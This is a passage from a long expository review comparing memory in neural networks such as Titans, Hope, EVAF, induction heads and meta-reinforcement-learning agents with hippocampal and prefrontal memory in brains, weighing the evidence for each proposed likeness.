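The small network is long-term compared with attention because it can hold information after the text has left the attention window. In CLS terms, though, it is the fast learner, and so more like the hippocampus than the neocortex. It can change substantially after one input, while the slow weights around it acquired their knowledge gradually from billions of tokens. Psychologists also use "long-term memory" for memories of an hour ago, which depend on the hippocampus, but the term can mislead readers who associate it with lasting knowledge in the neocortex.

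However, CLS theory also requires the fast store to perform pattern separation, and Titans has no component dedicated to this. If M is a single matrix that corrects each error fully, overlapping inputs interfere as they did in the two-weight unit. Training may produce more distinct keys, and extra layers let M store more complicated associations, but all items still share the same weights. Interference could explain the low score on texts with several keyed items, but so could a memory that is too small.

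*Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, states that a memory of this type also loses what it acquired from a context when that context ends. M then starts the next context from an initial state set by training. Gradient descent adjusts this initial state over many training sequences, so general lessons about what is worth storing do reach the slow weights, but nothing passes from M to the slow weights once training ends. An engineer could save M at the end of a session and reload it the next day, but that would only extend the life of the fast store, without changing the slow weights.

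Di Nepi and colleagues tested whether M could build up lasting knowledge by itself by freezing the rest of a trained model and updating only M on news articles. Over 50 passes, the model's scores changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training they slowly declined. This may be because M changed while the frozen weights kept producing keys and values suited to the old memory. A fast module may therefore be unable to replace the slow learner unless the two adapt together.

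### Hope and the appeal to brain rhythms

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues see the same lack of consolidation in language models generally, and they compare a trained model to a person with anterograde amnesia, like HM. The model has the knowledge it gained in training and whatever is in its context window, but nothing moves from the window into the slow weights.

*Nested Learning* builds on MIRAS, an earlier framework that treats sequence models as associative memories, which link keys to values. In MIRAS, models differ in the error they reduce and the method they use to reduce it. *Nested Learning* applies this description to the whole system, including its training algorithm. In this view, the parts of a transformer change at two extreme rates. Attention responds to every new input, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of the knowledge from training, never change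 during use. The paper introduces an architecture called Hope, which adds parts that change at rates in between.

Behrouz and colleagues use brain rhythms as the biological motivation for Hope's update rates. They associate fast gamma waves (30 to 150 cycles per second) with sensory information, beta waves (13 to 30) with active thinking, and slow delta and theta waves (0.5 to 8) with learning and consolidation. But these frequencies measure how often neural activity rises and falls, while Hope's rates measure how often weights change. Even the slowest of these waves completes a cycle in two seconds, whereas the prefrontal memory cells in Kitamura and colleagues' mice took weeks to mature. The rhythms support the idea that the brain works on several timescales, but not any particular set of update rates.

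The paper also distinguishes the rapid stabilisation of new memories from their later replay by the hippocampus during sleep. Behrouz and colleagues say they address only the rapid process, so their work leaves out the replay that CLS theory relies on to train the slow learner.

A second biological argument concerns structure. *Titans* appealed to memory systems with different neural structures. *Nested Learning*, published within a year, emphasises that the brain is uniform and that memory is distributed across it. Its main example is hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disable one half of the brain. Children who have this operation can grow up to lead largely normal lives. This is good evidence that a young brain can reassign functions, but HM lived for decades after his operation and the rest of his brain never took over the hippocampus's role in forming memories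 of events. Evidence from the brain supports both separate modules and a uniform structure, so it gives little reason to choose one design over the other.

#### Blocks that update at different rates

Hope first processes its input with a modified version of Titans. The original keeps the weights that produce keys and values fixed during use, whereas Hope produces the keys, values, correction sizes and decay with further small networks that also change as the model reads. Each of these networks generates its own target values. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes Hope as having "infinite, looped learning levels", but the experiments on learning new languages used only one to three additional levels of memory.

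The output then goes through a chain of feed-forward blocks, which Behrouz and colleagues call a continuum memory system. Each block has its own chunk length, C. It keeps its weights, W, unchanged for C tokens while it adds up the corrections that those tokens call for, then applies them all at once:

W ← W − Σ ηₜ∇L(W; xₜ).

The sum covers the C tokens in the chunk, and ηₜ is now the learning rate. For a language model, the loss L is the error in predicting the next token. If three blocks have chunk lengths of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, a text of 8,000 tokens changes the first block 16 times, the second four times and the third once.

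A block that updates rarely is not necessarily a slow learner in the CLS sense. Suppose a weight starts at 0, every observation is 1, and each observation calls for a correction of 1 per cent of the remaining error. After 100 observations, a block that updates every time reaches 0.63. A block that applies all 100 corrections together at the end changes more, reaching 1, because each correction is calculated from the starting value of 0 and so equals 0.01. In CLS theory, the neocortex learns slowly because each experience has little effect on it. In Hope, the size of that effect depends on the learning rate, which designers can set separately for each block.

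Behrouz and colleagues argue that the chain resists forgetting because a slower block may retain what a faster one has lost. Training can also pass this knowledge back to the faster block through its initial state. But the blocks do not replay past examples to one another. They all learn from the same stream as it arrives, so a slow block receives old and new material in the order of the text rather than interleaved.

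#### What the experiments found

In the most relevant experiment, which tested interference between languages, models received material on Manchu and Kalamang and had to translate phrases into English. One model relied on ordinary in-context learning, which uses the material in the context window without changing any weights. It did much worse when it studied the languages one after the other than when it studied each separately. Adding memory levels reduced this drop in performance. With three additional levels, Hope almost matched the scores that ordinary in-context learning had achieved on each language separately.

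Hope also did best on three tests in which models learned to sort texts into a growing set of categories. For these tests, the researchers converted the feed-forward layers of existing Llama 3 models into blocks with different update rates and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The version that relied on in-context learning received the same extra training but not the conversion, so extra training alone does not explain the result. The converted models kept full attention, so the improvement came from adding changing blocks to a transformer rather than replacing its context window.

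Without attention, Hope still has trouble retrieving exact details. On a test of retrieving several keyed items from 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8 per cent, compared with 8.2 for Titans and 61.4 for the transformer. Hope did better than both on general language tests, averaging 58.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for the transformer, when all three models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Removing the chain of blocks lowered Hope's average on reasoning tests by only 0.8 points, so most of its lead over the transformer must come from other parts of the design. Behrouz and colleagues say that they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general, and regard it as a natural consequence of compressing information into a network with limited capacity.

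Independent programmers have rebuilt Hope at a much smaller scale. *HOPE*, an unofficial version with 30.6 million parameters, trains in about seven hours on a graphics processor, and its blocks update every one, two or four chunks. Its developers state that no official code or weights exist. *Nested Learning Reproduction*, by the GitHub user kmccleary3301, checks that the update rules and connections behave as the paper specifies. Its stable default setting does not send training gradients back through the updates made during use. These projects can show whether the published equations are complete enough to program, but a model about one-fortieth the size of the largest Hope trained from scratch cannot confirm the paper's benchmark scores.

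*VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to images. It adds a control on the size of each update and proves that the resulting updates are non-expansive, meaning they do not amplify differences between memory states. Such a control can help because even a memory with a constant target can overshoot, as the one-weight example shows.

### Moving selected experiences into lasting weights

Titans discards what it has stored when the sequence ends, and Hope's blocks learn side by side without replay. *EVAF* (Echo-Valence Attractor Field; Han, 2026) tries to supply the missing step by choosing a few experiences and training them into weights that persist. Its fast store is a short list of vectors that the system places before the model's input and changes at each turn. Its slow store uses LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves the original weights fixed.

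A gate decides whether an experience enters the slow store. It considers surprise, S, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, and valence, V, which measures how emotionally charged the text is. The probability of storing the experience is

P = σ(kᵥ(V − τᵥ)) × σ(kₛ(S − τₛ)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives ½ when its input is 0. The two factors multiply, so an experience exactly at both thresholds, τᵥ and τₛ, has a one in four chance of entering, and a very surprising but emotionally neutral one has almost no chance. The constants kᵥ and kₛ set how sharply the chance rises around each threshold. In Han's main stream of 210 turns, the gate typically opened three to eight times.

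Each time it opens, the system briefly trains the LoRA weights on the new material, mixed with replayed samples from earlier in the stream. A penalty discourages the weights from moving far from their previous values. This design is the closest to CLS in function among those that change weights during use, because selected experiences pass from a temporary store into lasting weights, aided by replay. Han nevertheless says that EVAF is "not a cognitive model" and does not equate its fast store with the hippocampus or its LoRA weights with the cortex.

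EVAF's use of surprise and valence fits some accounts of consolidation better than others. Kumaran and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus replays important events more often, which is similar to favouring emotional material. Sun and colleagues argued that the neocortex should absorb what is predictable, which fits less well because surprise is also high for random noise. Only the valence score can keep such noise out of EVAF, and it comes from a program separate from the model, either a simple rule or a classifier that detects positive and negative language.

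Han measured the model's surprise at each stored sample before and after the update. Surprise fell in all 22 updates of the reference runs, which covered four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. When Han disabled the training step, surprise did not change, so the drop came from the weight changes. This test is easy to pass, because training on an example usually makes a model better at predicting it. The replayed samples were part of the same training, and Han accepts that improvement on them is not evidence of generalisation.

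A more demanding test measured how often stored facts about a persona appeared when the model wrote freely from prompts that did not mention them. They appeared 54 per cent of the time in GPT-2 with EVAF and 1 per cent of the time in the unmodified model. The result varied by 44 percentage points across only four runs, and Han reports that it is not statistically significant. A retrieval system was better at recognising the exact wording of stored facts. Han concludes that the two methods complement each other because the changed weights carry the persona's general character and retrieval supplies the details.

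In larger models, writing new experiences into lasting weights with the settings that worked for GPT-2 caused catastrophic forgetting. Han's first rule for adjusting those settings to model size failed on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which became much worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn from. Mistral needed a smaller learning rate, but Han based that correction on this one model. Without the penalty on large weight changes, learning also collapsed in models with 1.1 billion parameters or more, so replay alone did not protect them.

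## Experiments that compare memory in networks with memory in brains

Engineers can build a working network from an idea in memory research without learning whether brains use that idea. To test whether the network's memory works like a brain's, researchers have to compare the network with animals, people or brain recordings, or at least with a model built to explain them. They also need to compare a very different system with the same evidence, because the network's match means little if that system matches just as well.

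### Learning what is not yet useful

A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes in a maze. If an experimenter puts it back in the maze when it is hungry, it heads for the food. Blodgett described this in 1929, and psychologists call it latent learning, because the rat learned something it had no use for at the time.

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including the CLS theorist McClelland, argue that networks trained by gradient descent mostly lack this ability and that episodic memory can supply it. In the original CLS theory, the fast store was needed to prevent interference. The new argument adds a second benefit: a stored episode remains available for purposes nobody foresaw when it happened.

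A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" usually learns to answer "Who did Plato teach?" but often fails on "Who taught Aristotle?", a failure known as the reversal curse. With the sentence in its context window, the same model answers both questions. The model can therefore reverse the relation, but training stored the fact in a form that lets it answer only the first question. Retrieval could solve this by putting the original sentence in the context window.

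Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks. In each, the training included information that the learner never had to use in the way the test required.

| Task | Training | Latent test |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | 4,096 codes, each with 40 input symbols. Some symbols appeared in a code's definition but never in a message encoded with it | Encode a message made up only of those symbols, without seeing the definition |
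| Simple reversals | 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, and the reversals of 19,800 of them | Give the 200 missing reversals |
| Semantic structure | 11,000 documents about 1,100 entities arranged in categories | Choose among 64 answers to questions that need a reversal or another inference |
| Mazes | Routes to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze | Reach the other five objects, which the agent had often passed |

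One learner relied on its slow weights and the current context. The other also had "oracle retrieval", in which the experimenters chose past episodes to place in its context during both training and testing. At least one episode was relevant, and in most tasks the others were random distractors. The second learner was not trained to predict the retrieved text, so it got no extra practice on the facts.

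On codebooks and simple reversals, the learner without retrieval scored close to zero on the latent tests. It could still state the code's definition or the original fact, and it could do the task when the information was in its context. The learner with retrieval did very well on both tests. In the mazes, retrieval improved performance significantly, but the agent still reached unpractised objects much less often than practised ones.

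Retrieval helped less on the semantic task. When the documents contained strong associations, both learners did fairly well, because a model trained on many examples of winged birds can predict that an eagle has wings. Weakening these associations lowered both scores and made the advantage of retrieval clearer, though still limited.

Training must also teach a network how to use retrieved episodes. In the reversal task, one in eight training sequences showed a fact and its reversal side by side. When Lampinen and colleagues left these sequences out, the learner with retrieval got only about 12 per cent of the latent reversals right. A similar change to the codebook task reduced the learner's score there to about 6 per cent. Retrieving irrelevant episodes did not help, so the benefit of retrieval did not come merely from having more text in the context.

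The evidence from animals and people is less consistent. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which Kimble and Greene found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions, and a 1982 study in which Kimble, Jordan and BreMiller reported that such rats did show it. They cite a 2000 study of people with amnesia both as evidence that latent learning involves episodic memory and as evidence that some of it does not depend on the medial temporal lobe. The study's title refers to "disrupted representational but preserved attentional processes", which may explain why it can support both claims. Lampinen and colleagues therefore claim only that episodic memory contributes to some forms of latent learning.

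The experiments show only a broad similarity in behaviour, since the networks were not fitted to data from any animal. They also leave out the hardest part of remembering, finding the right episode among thousands. A closer parallel to a lesion study would be to train a network with retrieval and then switch retrieval off.

A learner with no episodic store could pass the same tests if its trainers generated the missing reversals and added them to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that someone would have to guess in advance which questions will matter. Their result therefore gives engineers a reason to keep old records even after training the slow weights on them, regardless of how the hippocampus works.

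### Attention and a model of the hippocampus

The comparison between attention and the hippocampus is more mathematical. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) starts from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), a model that neuroscientists built to explain recordings from the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. TEM learns to predict its next observation as it moves through an environment. Suppose it observes a cat, moves north to a dog, east to a frog, and south to a pig. If it now moves west, it should predict the cat. It has never taken that last step before, so to predict correctly it must have learned that the four moves lead back to the start.

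One part of TEM keeps a code for its current location and updates the code with every move. Another part remembers what was at each location. To store a memory, TEM multiplies every number in the location code by every number in the code for the object, which produces a combined pattern p. It adds these patterns to a matrix of fast weights and reads the matrix with a query q:

M = Σ pᵢ ⊗ pᵢ, Mq = Σ (pᵢ · q)pᵢ.

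With two places and two objects, each pattern has four entries, which stand for cat at place 1, dog at place 1, cat at place 2 and dog at place 2. Suppose the matrix stores two memories, a cat at place 1 as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a dog at place 2 as (0, 0, 0, 1). To find what is at place 1, TEM uses the query (1, 1, 0, 0), which includes both objects at that place. The query has an overlap of 1 with the first memory and 0 with the second, so the matrix returns the cat. A query for the cat would return place 1 in the same way.

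The second equation weights each stored pattern by its similarity to the query, as attention would if it had no softmax. Whittington and colleagues show that when the query specifies only a location, the calculation simplifies further. The locations then act as keys and queries, and the objects act as values.

The equivalence depends on several simplifications. The derivation uses a single retrieval step without a non-linear function, whereas TEM normally repeats the step, applying such a function each time, until the pattern settles. The derivation also treats two additional weighting factors as constant. Whittington and colleagues restored the softmax when they built a transformer version of TEM.

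Whittington and colleagues also changed the transformer's position code, which marks where each item comes in a sequence. In the original design this code is fixed, but in theirs the network learns to update it after every move. They also made the keys and queries depend only on position, and the values only on sensory input. An ordinary language model has none of these restrictions.

After training, some units in the position code resembled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. Others resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. The researchers had trained the network only to predict upcoming sensory input, without fitting it to recordings. They then displayed its activity maps alongside published maps from animals.

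The match with place cells was less complete. The units that calculate the softmax were active in only a few locations, as place cells are, and those locations changed at random between environments. But the locations where real place cells fire do not change entirely at random, because the new locations tend to fit the firing of particular grid cells. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may contain a second group of cells that inherit their activity from grid cells. The combined activity of the two groups would then look like the recordings.

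This is a similarity in computation between a modified transformer and a theory of the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues say they base their case on the mathematical relationship rather than on the resemblance between units and cells. The resemblance alone would not be enough, because TEM also produces grid-like units, as do several recurrent networks trained on navigation.

The mathematics also leaves open which brain circuit would do the computation. *The neuroscience of transformers* proposes that the neocortex performs transformer-like operations within the layers of a single column, a narrow vertical block of tissue. In the hippocampal system, the same operations would be spread around a loop from the entorhinal cortex through the dentate gyrus and CA3 to CA1. *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention* places the comparison between query and key inside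 individual neurons, with the neuron's own activity acting as the query and travelling back into its dendrites to meet incoming signals. Whittington and colleagues note that people with major hippocampal damage can talk and understand speech. If the brain uses attention-like computation for language, at least some of it must take place outside the hippocampus.

### Induction heads and the order of recall

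Whittington and colleagues had to modify the transformer to obtain their result. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, instead looked for similarities to human memory in unmodified language models. They concentrated on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. A transformer has many attention heads, and each carries out its own attention calculation. If a text contains "lamp, road, bell" and later "road" again, an induction head attends to "bell" and makes it more likely as the next word.

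People do something similar in free recall. After recalling one word from a list, they tend to recall a word that was near it, and more often one that came after it than one that came before. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) attributes this to a mental context that changes slowly as the person studies the list:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ.

Here t is the context, c is what the latest word contributes, β sets the size of that contribution and ρ keeps the length of t constant. Suppose the list is "lamp, road, bell, coat", with β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8. When the person studies "bell", the context contains "road" with a weight of 0.6. When they reach "coat", this weight has faded to 0.48. If they later recall "road" and it re-enters the context, "bell" therefore matches best, followed by "coat". Recalling "road" can also bring back the context that came before it, which makes "lamp" more likely.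 If β were 1, the context would contain only the latest word and recall would follow the list exactly.

Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR has the same form as one kind of induction circuit. The circuit's first head finds the earlier "road" and passes on its position, and the second head uses that position to find the next word. CMR follows the same two steps but uses a context instead of a position, and its memory matrices work like attention without the softmax. But CMR has to update its context one word at a time, while a transformer can process all positions in parallel.

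They then fitted CMR to attention heads in 12 models by adjusting its four parameters to match each head's average attention score at each distance from the repeated word. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those from earlier studies of people. The researchers used human data only in the form of these published values and recall curves, and did not fit a transformer to anyone's responses.

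CMR can also closely fit behavior that does not resemble human recall. It fitted a head that attends to earlier copies of the same word rather than to the words that follow them. With β at 1, it would describe a machine that only repeats lists in order. The case for a likeness to human recall therefore depends mainly on the fitted values of β being below 1.

Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10 per cent of heads that CMR fitted best. In most models, this reduced the benefit of a long context more than removing the same number of random heads did. They warn that other heads can compensate for missing ones, and that the removed heads may matter for reasons unrelated to CMR. Similarly, Salehjahromi and colleagues say that a component with a strong effect in such an intervention may be one step in a distributed process rather than the place where information is stored.

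A later experiment examined the models' predictions and found much less resemblance to people. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle. They averaged the models' next-word predictions over 5,000 shuffled lists to cancel out the effects of meaning.

People would favour the word after the repeated one, then the word before it, then words two places away. Five of the models favoured only the next word over the words around it. One of the other three favoured the repeated word itself, and the two Llama models had almost no preference. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the pattern is specific to transformers rather than simply a copy of human memory.

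They also confirmed that induction heads matter for this behaviour. In one version of Mistral, the very next word had a probability of 4.3 per cent with one induction head removed and 1.4 per cent with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads instead raised it to 6.9 per cent. In a second task, models were given examples of repeated 14-letter lists and then had to repeat a new one. One Llama model moved correctly to the next letter 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 28 per cent with 50 induction heads removed, but only to 90 per cent with 50 random heads removed.

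The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Ji-An and colleagues fitted attention scores before the softmax, a step that greatly magnifies the differences between scores. A difference of 5 between two scores becomes a ratio of about 150 to 1 between their attention weights. A head's scores can therefore fall gradually on both sides of the peak, as human recall does, while the model predicts only the next word.

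The evidence supports a similarity in computation, since both CMR and induction circuits use a repeated item to find what came next. It does not support a close similarity in behaviour, and neither study tested brain circuitry. Other systems would also show the computational similarity. *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory* connects CMR to an older design for machine translation. A short program that finds the last occurrence of a word and prints the word after it would reproduce the main result of Bajaj and colleagues.

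### Separate keys and values

TEM stores a location and an object as one combined pattern. Hopfield networks, the classical model of long-term memory in neuroscience, also store whole patterns. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie instead assign the keys to the hippocampus and the values to the neocortex. According to the summary in *Time-Local Transformer*, the keys are optimised for telling memories apart and the values for fidelity.

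This would ease the conflict between keeping similar experiences apart and learning what they share, because the keys can differ while the contents remain similar.

Gershman and colleagues argue that the proposal also explains why people can recognise something as familiar without recalling anything about it. A cue could match a key well without the brain retrieving the value. But other theories also explain familiarity. Gershman and colleagues bring together existing findings rather than fitting a model to new recordings, and they describe the connections as speculative.

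Gershman and colleagues make a prediction that could distinguish their account from others. Learning sometimes pushes the codes for similar memories further apart, an effect called repulsion. If only the keys have moved, the stored content is intact and the effect should be reversible. They say that nobody has yet tested this in long-term memory.

*Biological learning in key-value memory networks* describes a key-value memory that learns by biologically plausible rules and performs about as well as classical Hopfield networks. This shows that neurons could in principle implement such a memory. Because the two designs perform similarly, an experimenter could not tell them apart by measuring only how much a system remembers.

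Repulsion alone does not reveal a separate memory system either. Wammes and colleagues scanned people's brains as they repeatedly saw pairs of objects. When the two objects were moderately similar at first, their codes became less alike in the dentate gyrus, but not in other parts of the hippocampus. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, adapted the experiment for six language models by repeating pairs of words or word fragments in the context window. They measured how similar the two items' codes were in the last layer at the first presentation and after many repetitions.

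Moderately similar pairs again became less alike. The effect was stronger when the second item resembled many other words the model might have expected. Researchers cannot easily measure this kind of competition in a brain. The slow weights did not change, and the models had no separate memory store and no component built to resemble the dentate gyrus. A result that seems to implicate one part of the hippocampus in people can therefore arise in a network that has no such part.

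The cause may also be different. In the last layer, a code largely reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. After many repetitions, the model predicts the second item after the first and the first after the second, which could make the two items' codes less similar. This would not by itself explain why moderately similar pairs changed most. Two of the models also began to make more mistakes as the repetitions continued, one of them after only 40 repetitions, although the whole sequence still fitted in the context window. Kolling and colleagues do not yet have a good explanation for this early forgetting.

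### Gates for working memory

Memory that lasts for seconds raises a different problem, which is deciding what to hold and when to use it. Suppose a person has one red slot and one blue slot in working memory and must store 7 in red, store 4 in blue, ignore 9, and say whether the red number is 7.

Input gating controls what enters memory. It lets 7 into the red slot and 4 into the blue slot, and keeps 9 out. Output gating controls which stored items affect the response. When the question comes, it lets the red slot influence the answer and blocks the blue one. In a system with only an input gate, both 7 and 4 would influence the answer.

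O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making Working Memory Work*, built a model in which the prefrontal cortex holds items in memory and the basal ganglia control access to them. The prefrontal part is divided into groups of neurons that can be updated separately. Each group keeps its contents by default. When certain neurons in the striatum fire, they lift inhibition of the thalamus, and the corresponding group takes in new information. The striatum learns when to do this from dopamine-based signals, so the model learns which items are worth holding.

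One of their tests, the 1-2-AX task, shows why separate gates are useful. A person watches a stream of digits and letters. The target is an A followed by an X if the last digit was 1, or a B followed by a Y if it was 2. The person must keep the digit in memory while repeatedly replacing the letter, so a single gate that updated everything at once would fail.

The model learned this task and compared favourably with networks trained by standard gradient methods. One of those networks was an LSTM, which also has learned gates but no counterpart to the striatum, the thalamus or dopamine. The model's success therefore supports gating in general but not this particular circuit. The circuit's plausibility comes from the anatomy and physiology that O'Reilly and Frank used to design it.

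Transformers have no gates of this kind built in. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) examined whether training could produce something equivalent. They trained a small, attention-only transformer on a sequence task based on one that cognitive neuroscientists had designed to study gating. They found that the trained network's attention had specialised in ways that mirrored input and output gating in the earlier models.

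Keys and queries make this possible. In the example with the coloured slots, a network can give the 7 a key that marks it as the current red item, and the 9 a key that no later question will match. This has the effect of an input gate. When the question comes, the network can form a query that matches the red item and not the blue one, which has the effect of an output gate.

Traylor and colleagues looked inside the network and found a likeness in computation, which is more informative than a match in test scores. An LSTM could pass the same behavioural test with gates that its designers built in. But the researchers compared the network with the gating operations of other models and did not fit it to brain recordings. The network also learned what to attend to through gradient descent rather than a dopamine-like signal.

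The two systems also handle unwanted information differently. In the model of O'Reilly and Frank, an ignored item never enters the slot, and a new item replaces the old one. A transformer keeps the 9 in its context window but does not retrieve it. An experimenter could test this difference by asking without warning for an item that the system had been told to ignore. A transformer trained to answer such questions could still find the 9, whereas the gated model would not have it in the slot.

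## Evidence that slow learning can produce a second, faster learner

Gradient descent taught the transformer in Traylor and colleagues' study to control its memory. It can also produce a second learner inside the network, as in Hochreiter and colleagues' 2001 experiment, where the network received the correct answer at every step. Animals rarely get correct answers, but they do get rewards, and according to one theory, the brain's reward system turns the prefrontal cortex into such a learner.

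### Training by reward

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, set out the theory and tested it in simulations. They call the effect meta-reinforcement learning because a slow reward-based learning process, which changes the network's weights, gives rise to a fast one that takes place in the network's activity.

They expect the effect when three conditions hold. The network must be recurrent, so that its activity can carry information forward, and its inputs must include its last action and the resulting reward. A reward-based algorithm must adjust its weights. Finally, it must face a series of related tasks instead of a single one. If the left lever always gave more reward, training could make the network choose left every time. But when the better lever differs from task to task, no fixed preference yields much reward, so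 training can increase the reward only by making the network's choices depend on recent outcomes.

The simplest demonstration used a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options that pay off with unknown probabilities. The researchers set new probabilities for each training episode, then froze the weights and gave the network further problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems.

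In another version, the two probabilities always added up to 1, so a run of failures on the left was also evidence that the right was good. The researchers then gave networks trained on each version the same problem, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The network trained on linked options found the better one sooner. Its inner learner had learned to use the link between the options, which nobody had built into the training algorithm.

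An inner learner can also change its own speed. A simple learner keeps an estimate, V, of what an option is worth and moves it towards each new reward, r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

If an option's estimated value V is 0.8 and it stops producing rewards, two unrewarded choices lower V to 0.65 when the learning rate α is 0.1, and to 0.2 when α is 0.5. A high α suits an environment that changes often, while a low α suits a stable one with noisy rewards. Behrens and colleagues found that people learn faster when reward probabilities change frequently. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 episodes that varied in stability, froze its weights and tested it on a similar task. The reward probabilities stayed the same for 100 trials and switched every 25 trials for another 100. The network's choices implied a higher α during the changeable period, and about 37 per cent of its units tracked how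 changeable the environment was.

The implied values of α were thousands of times larger than 0.00005, the learning rate of the algorithm that had trained the weights. The researchers cite this gap as evidence that the two learners differ. The comparison is loose, however, because the algorithm's learning rate scales changes in the weights, while α scales changes in an estimate of reward. The stronger evidence is that α rose and fell while the weights stayed the same.

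The three conditions do not guarantee a good inner learner. In a simulation of Harlow's experiment with monkeys, the network had to work out which of two unfamiliar images brought a reward. After training, it needed only one trial with each new pair, as Harlow's monkeys had after long practice. But only 14 of the 50 trained networks reached the highest level of performance, and the published learning curve is an average of those 14.

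#### A result that resembles planning

In the two-step task, a player first chooses between options A and B. Option A usually leads to one place and option B to another, and the chance of finding a reward in each place changes over time. Suppose the player chooses A but arrives at the place B usually leads to, and finds a reward there. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions would choose A again, while one that takes into account where the options usually lead would choose B.

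With its weights frozen, the network behaved like the second kind of learner, as people and rats typically do, even though the algorithm that trained it belongs to the first kind. Psychologists call the second kind "model-based" because it uses a model of where each action leads.

A network could produce this behaviour without predicting where either option would lead. It could track which place has recently given good rewards and choose the option that training has linked to that place. Showing that the network searches through possible outcomes would require evidence from inside it, such as activity that represents each option's outcome before the choice.

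### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

In the proposed mapping, the recurrent network corresponds to the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. The training algorithm corresponds to dopamine, which adjusts the connections in this circuit over many tasks. Dopamine still signals reward prediction error, as in the standard account, but most learning within a task comes from prefrontal activity.

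This helps explain a finding that does not fit the simplest account of dopamine. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues rewarded monkeys for looking at a target on one side but not the other, and sometimes switched which side was rewarded. After a monkey discovered that one target had changed in value, its dopamine neurons immediately responded differently to the other target as well. The same thing happened in the simulation. The model calculates its prediction error from the recurrent network's estimate of expected reward, and the network had learned that the targets change together.

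The theory also suggests a second role for dopamine. A network with frozen weights still needs information about recent rewards, and in most of the simulations the researchers supplied the reward itself as an input. They point out that dopamine or the taste of juice could provide the same information. A version that received the prediction error instead of the reward behaved similarly on the same tasks.

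They used this second version to simulate an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, who had blocked rats' dopamine activity when one of two levers delivered food. The rats then chose that lever less often. Changing the corresponding input shifted the frozen network's choices in the same direction. The standard account can also explain the rats' behaviour, through changes in connection strength, so the original experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. The simulation also does not show whether the inner learner had learned to maximise the signal or to treat it as evidence of food.

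The simulations reproduce broad patterns in behaviour and brain activity, and Wang and colleagues did not adjust the model to fit the data closely. They treated the whole prefrontal circuit as a single network, usually with only 48 LSTM units, and ignored the differences between prefrontal regions, so the match is mainly in function. They also propose a shared mechanism, which can be tested. If they are right, disrupting brief dopamine signals during early training should hinder the development of model-based behaviour, and disabling the prefrontal cortex should remove the model-based component of dopamine signals. These experiments would also be relevant to other accounts of what dopamine does for the cortex, including Steven Byrnes's.

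### Saving the results in an external memory

The inner learner in these simulations forgets everything when its activity is reset, so it has to start again if an old task returns. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, solved this problem with a table of keys and values like those used in episodic control. At the end of each task, the agent saves its LSTM's cell state, the part that carries information from step to step. The key is a code for the context in which the task appeared. When a similar context returns, the agent retrieves the saved state and adds it to the current one:

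cₜ = iₜ ∘ c_in + fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + rₜ ∘ c_ep.

Here c_in is the new input, cₜ₋₁ is the previous state and c_ep is the state retrieved from memory. The symbol ∘ multiplies matching entries. The three gates, i, f and r, control how much each source contributes, and the network learns how to set them.

In each task of the first experiment, the agent chose ten times among ten arms. One arm paid 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. An agent that tries the arms in random order takes 5.5 choices on average to reach the good one, which uses up about half the task. Each task came with a ten-digit binary "barcode", and each barcode returned ten times. The researchers regularly changed which arm went with which barcode, so the slow weights could not learn the pairings. The agent with the external memory earned much more than one without it, even when the second agent received the barcode as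 an input.

A harder version replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters and used a new drawing each time a character reappeared. On the first encounter with a character, the agent did about as well as standard bandit algorithms. It improved with each later encounter, even though its weights were frozen, and soon outperformed those algorithms. The agent without the memory did not improve. In a small maze, after one visit, the agent with the memory took a nearly direct route to the goal the next time the same barcode appeared.

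The external memory adds storage, not a second way of learning. The slow weights determine how the agent learns, the LSTM's activity holds what the agent has learned so far, and the external memory saves that activity for later. Without the external memory, the agent can still learn each task but has to relearn it when the task comes up again.

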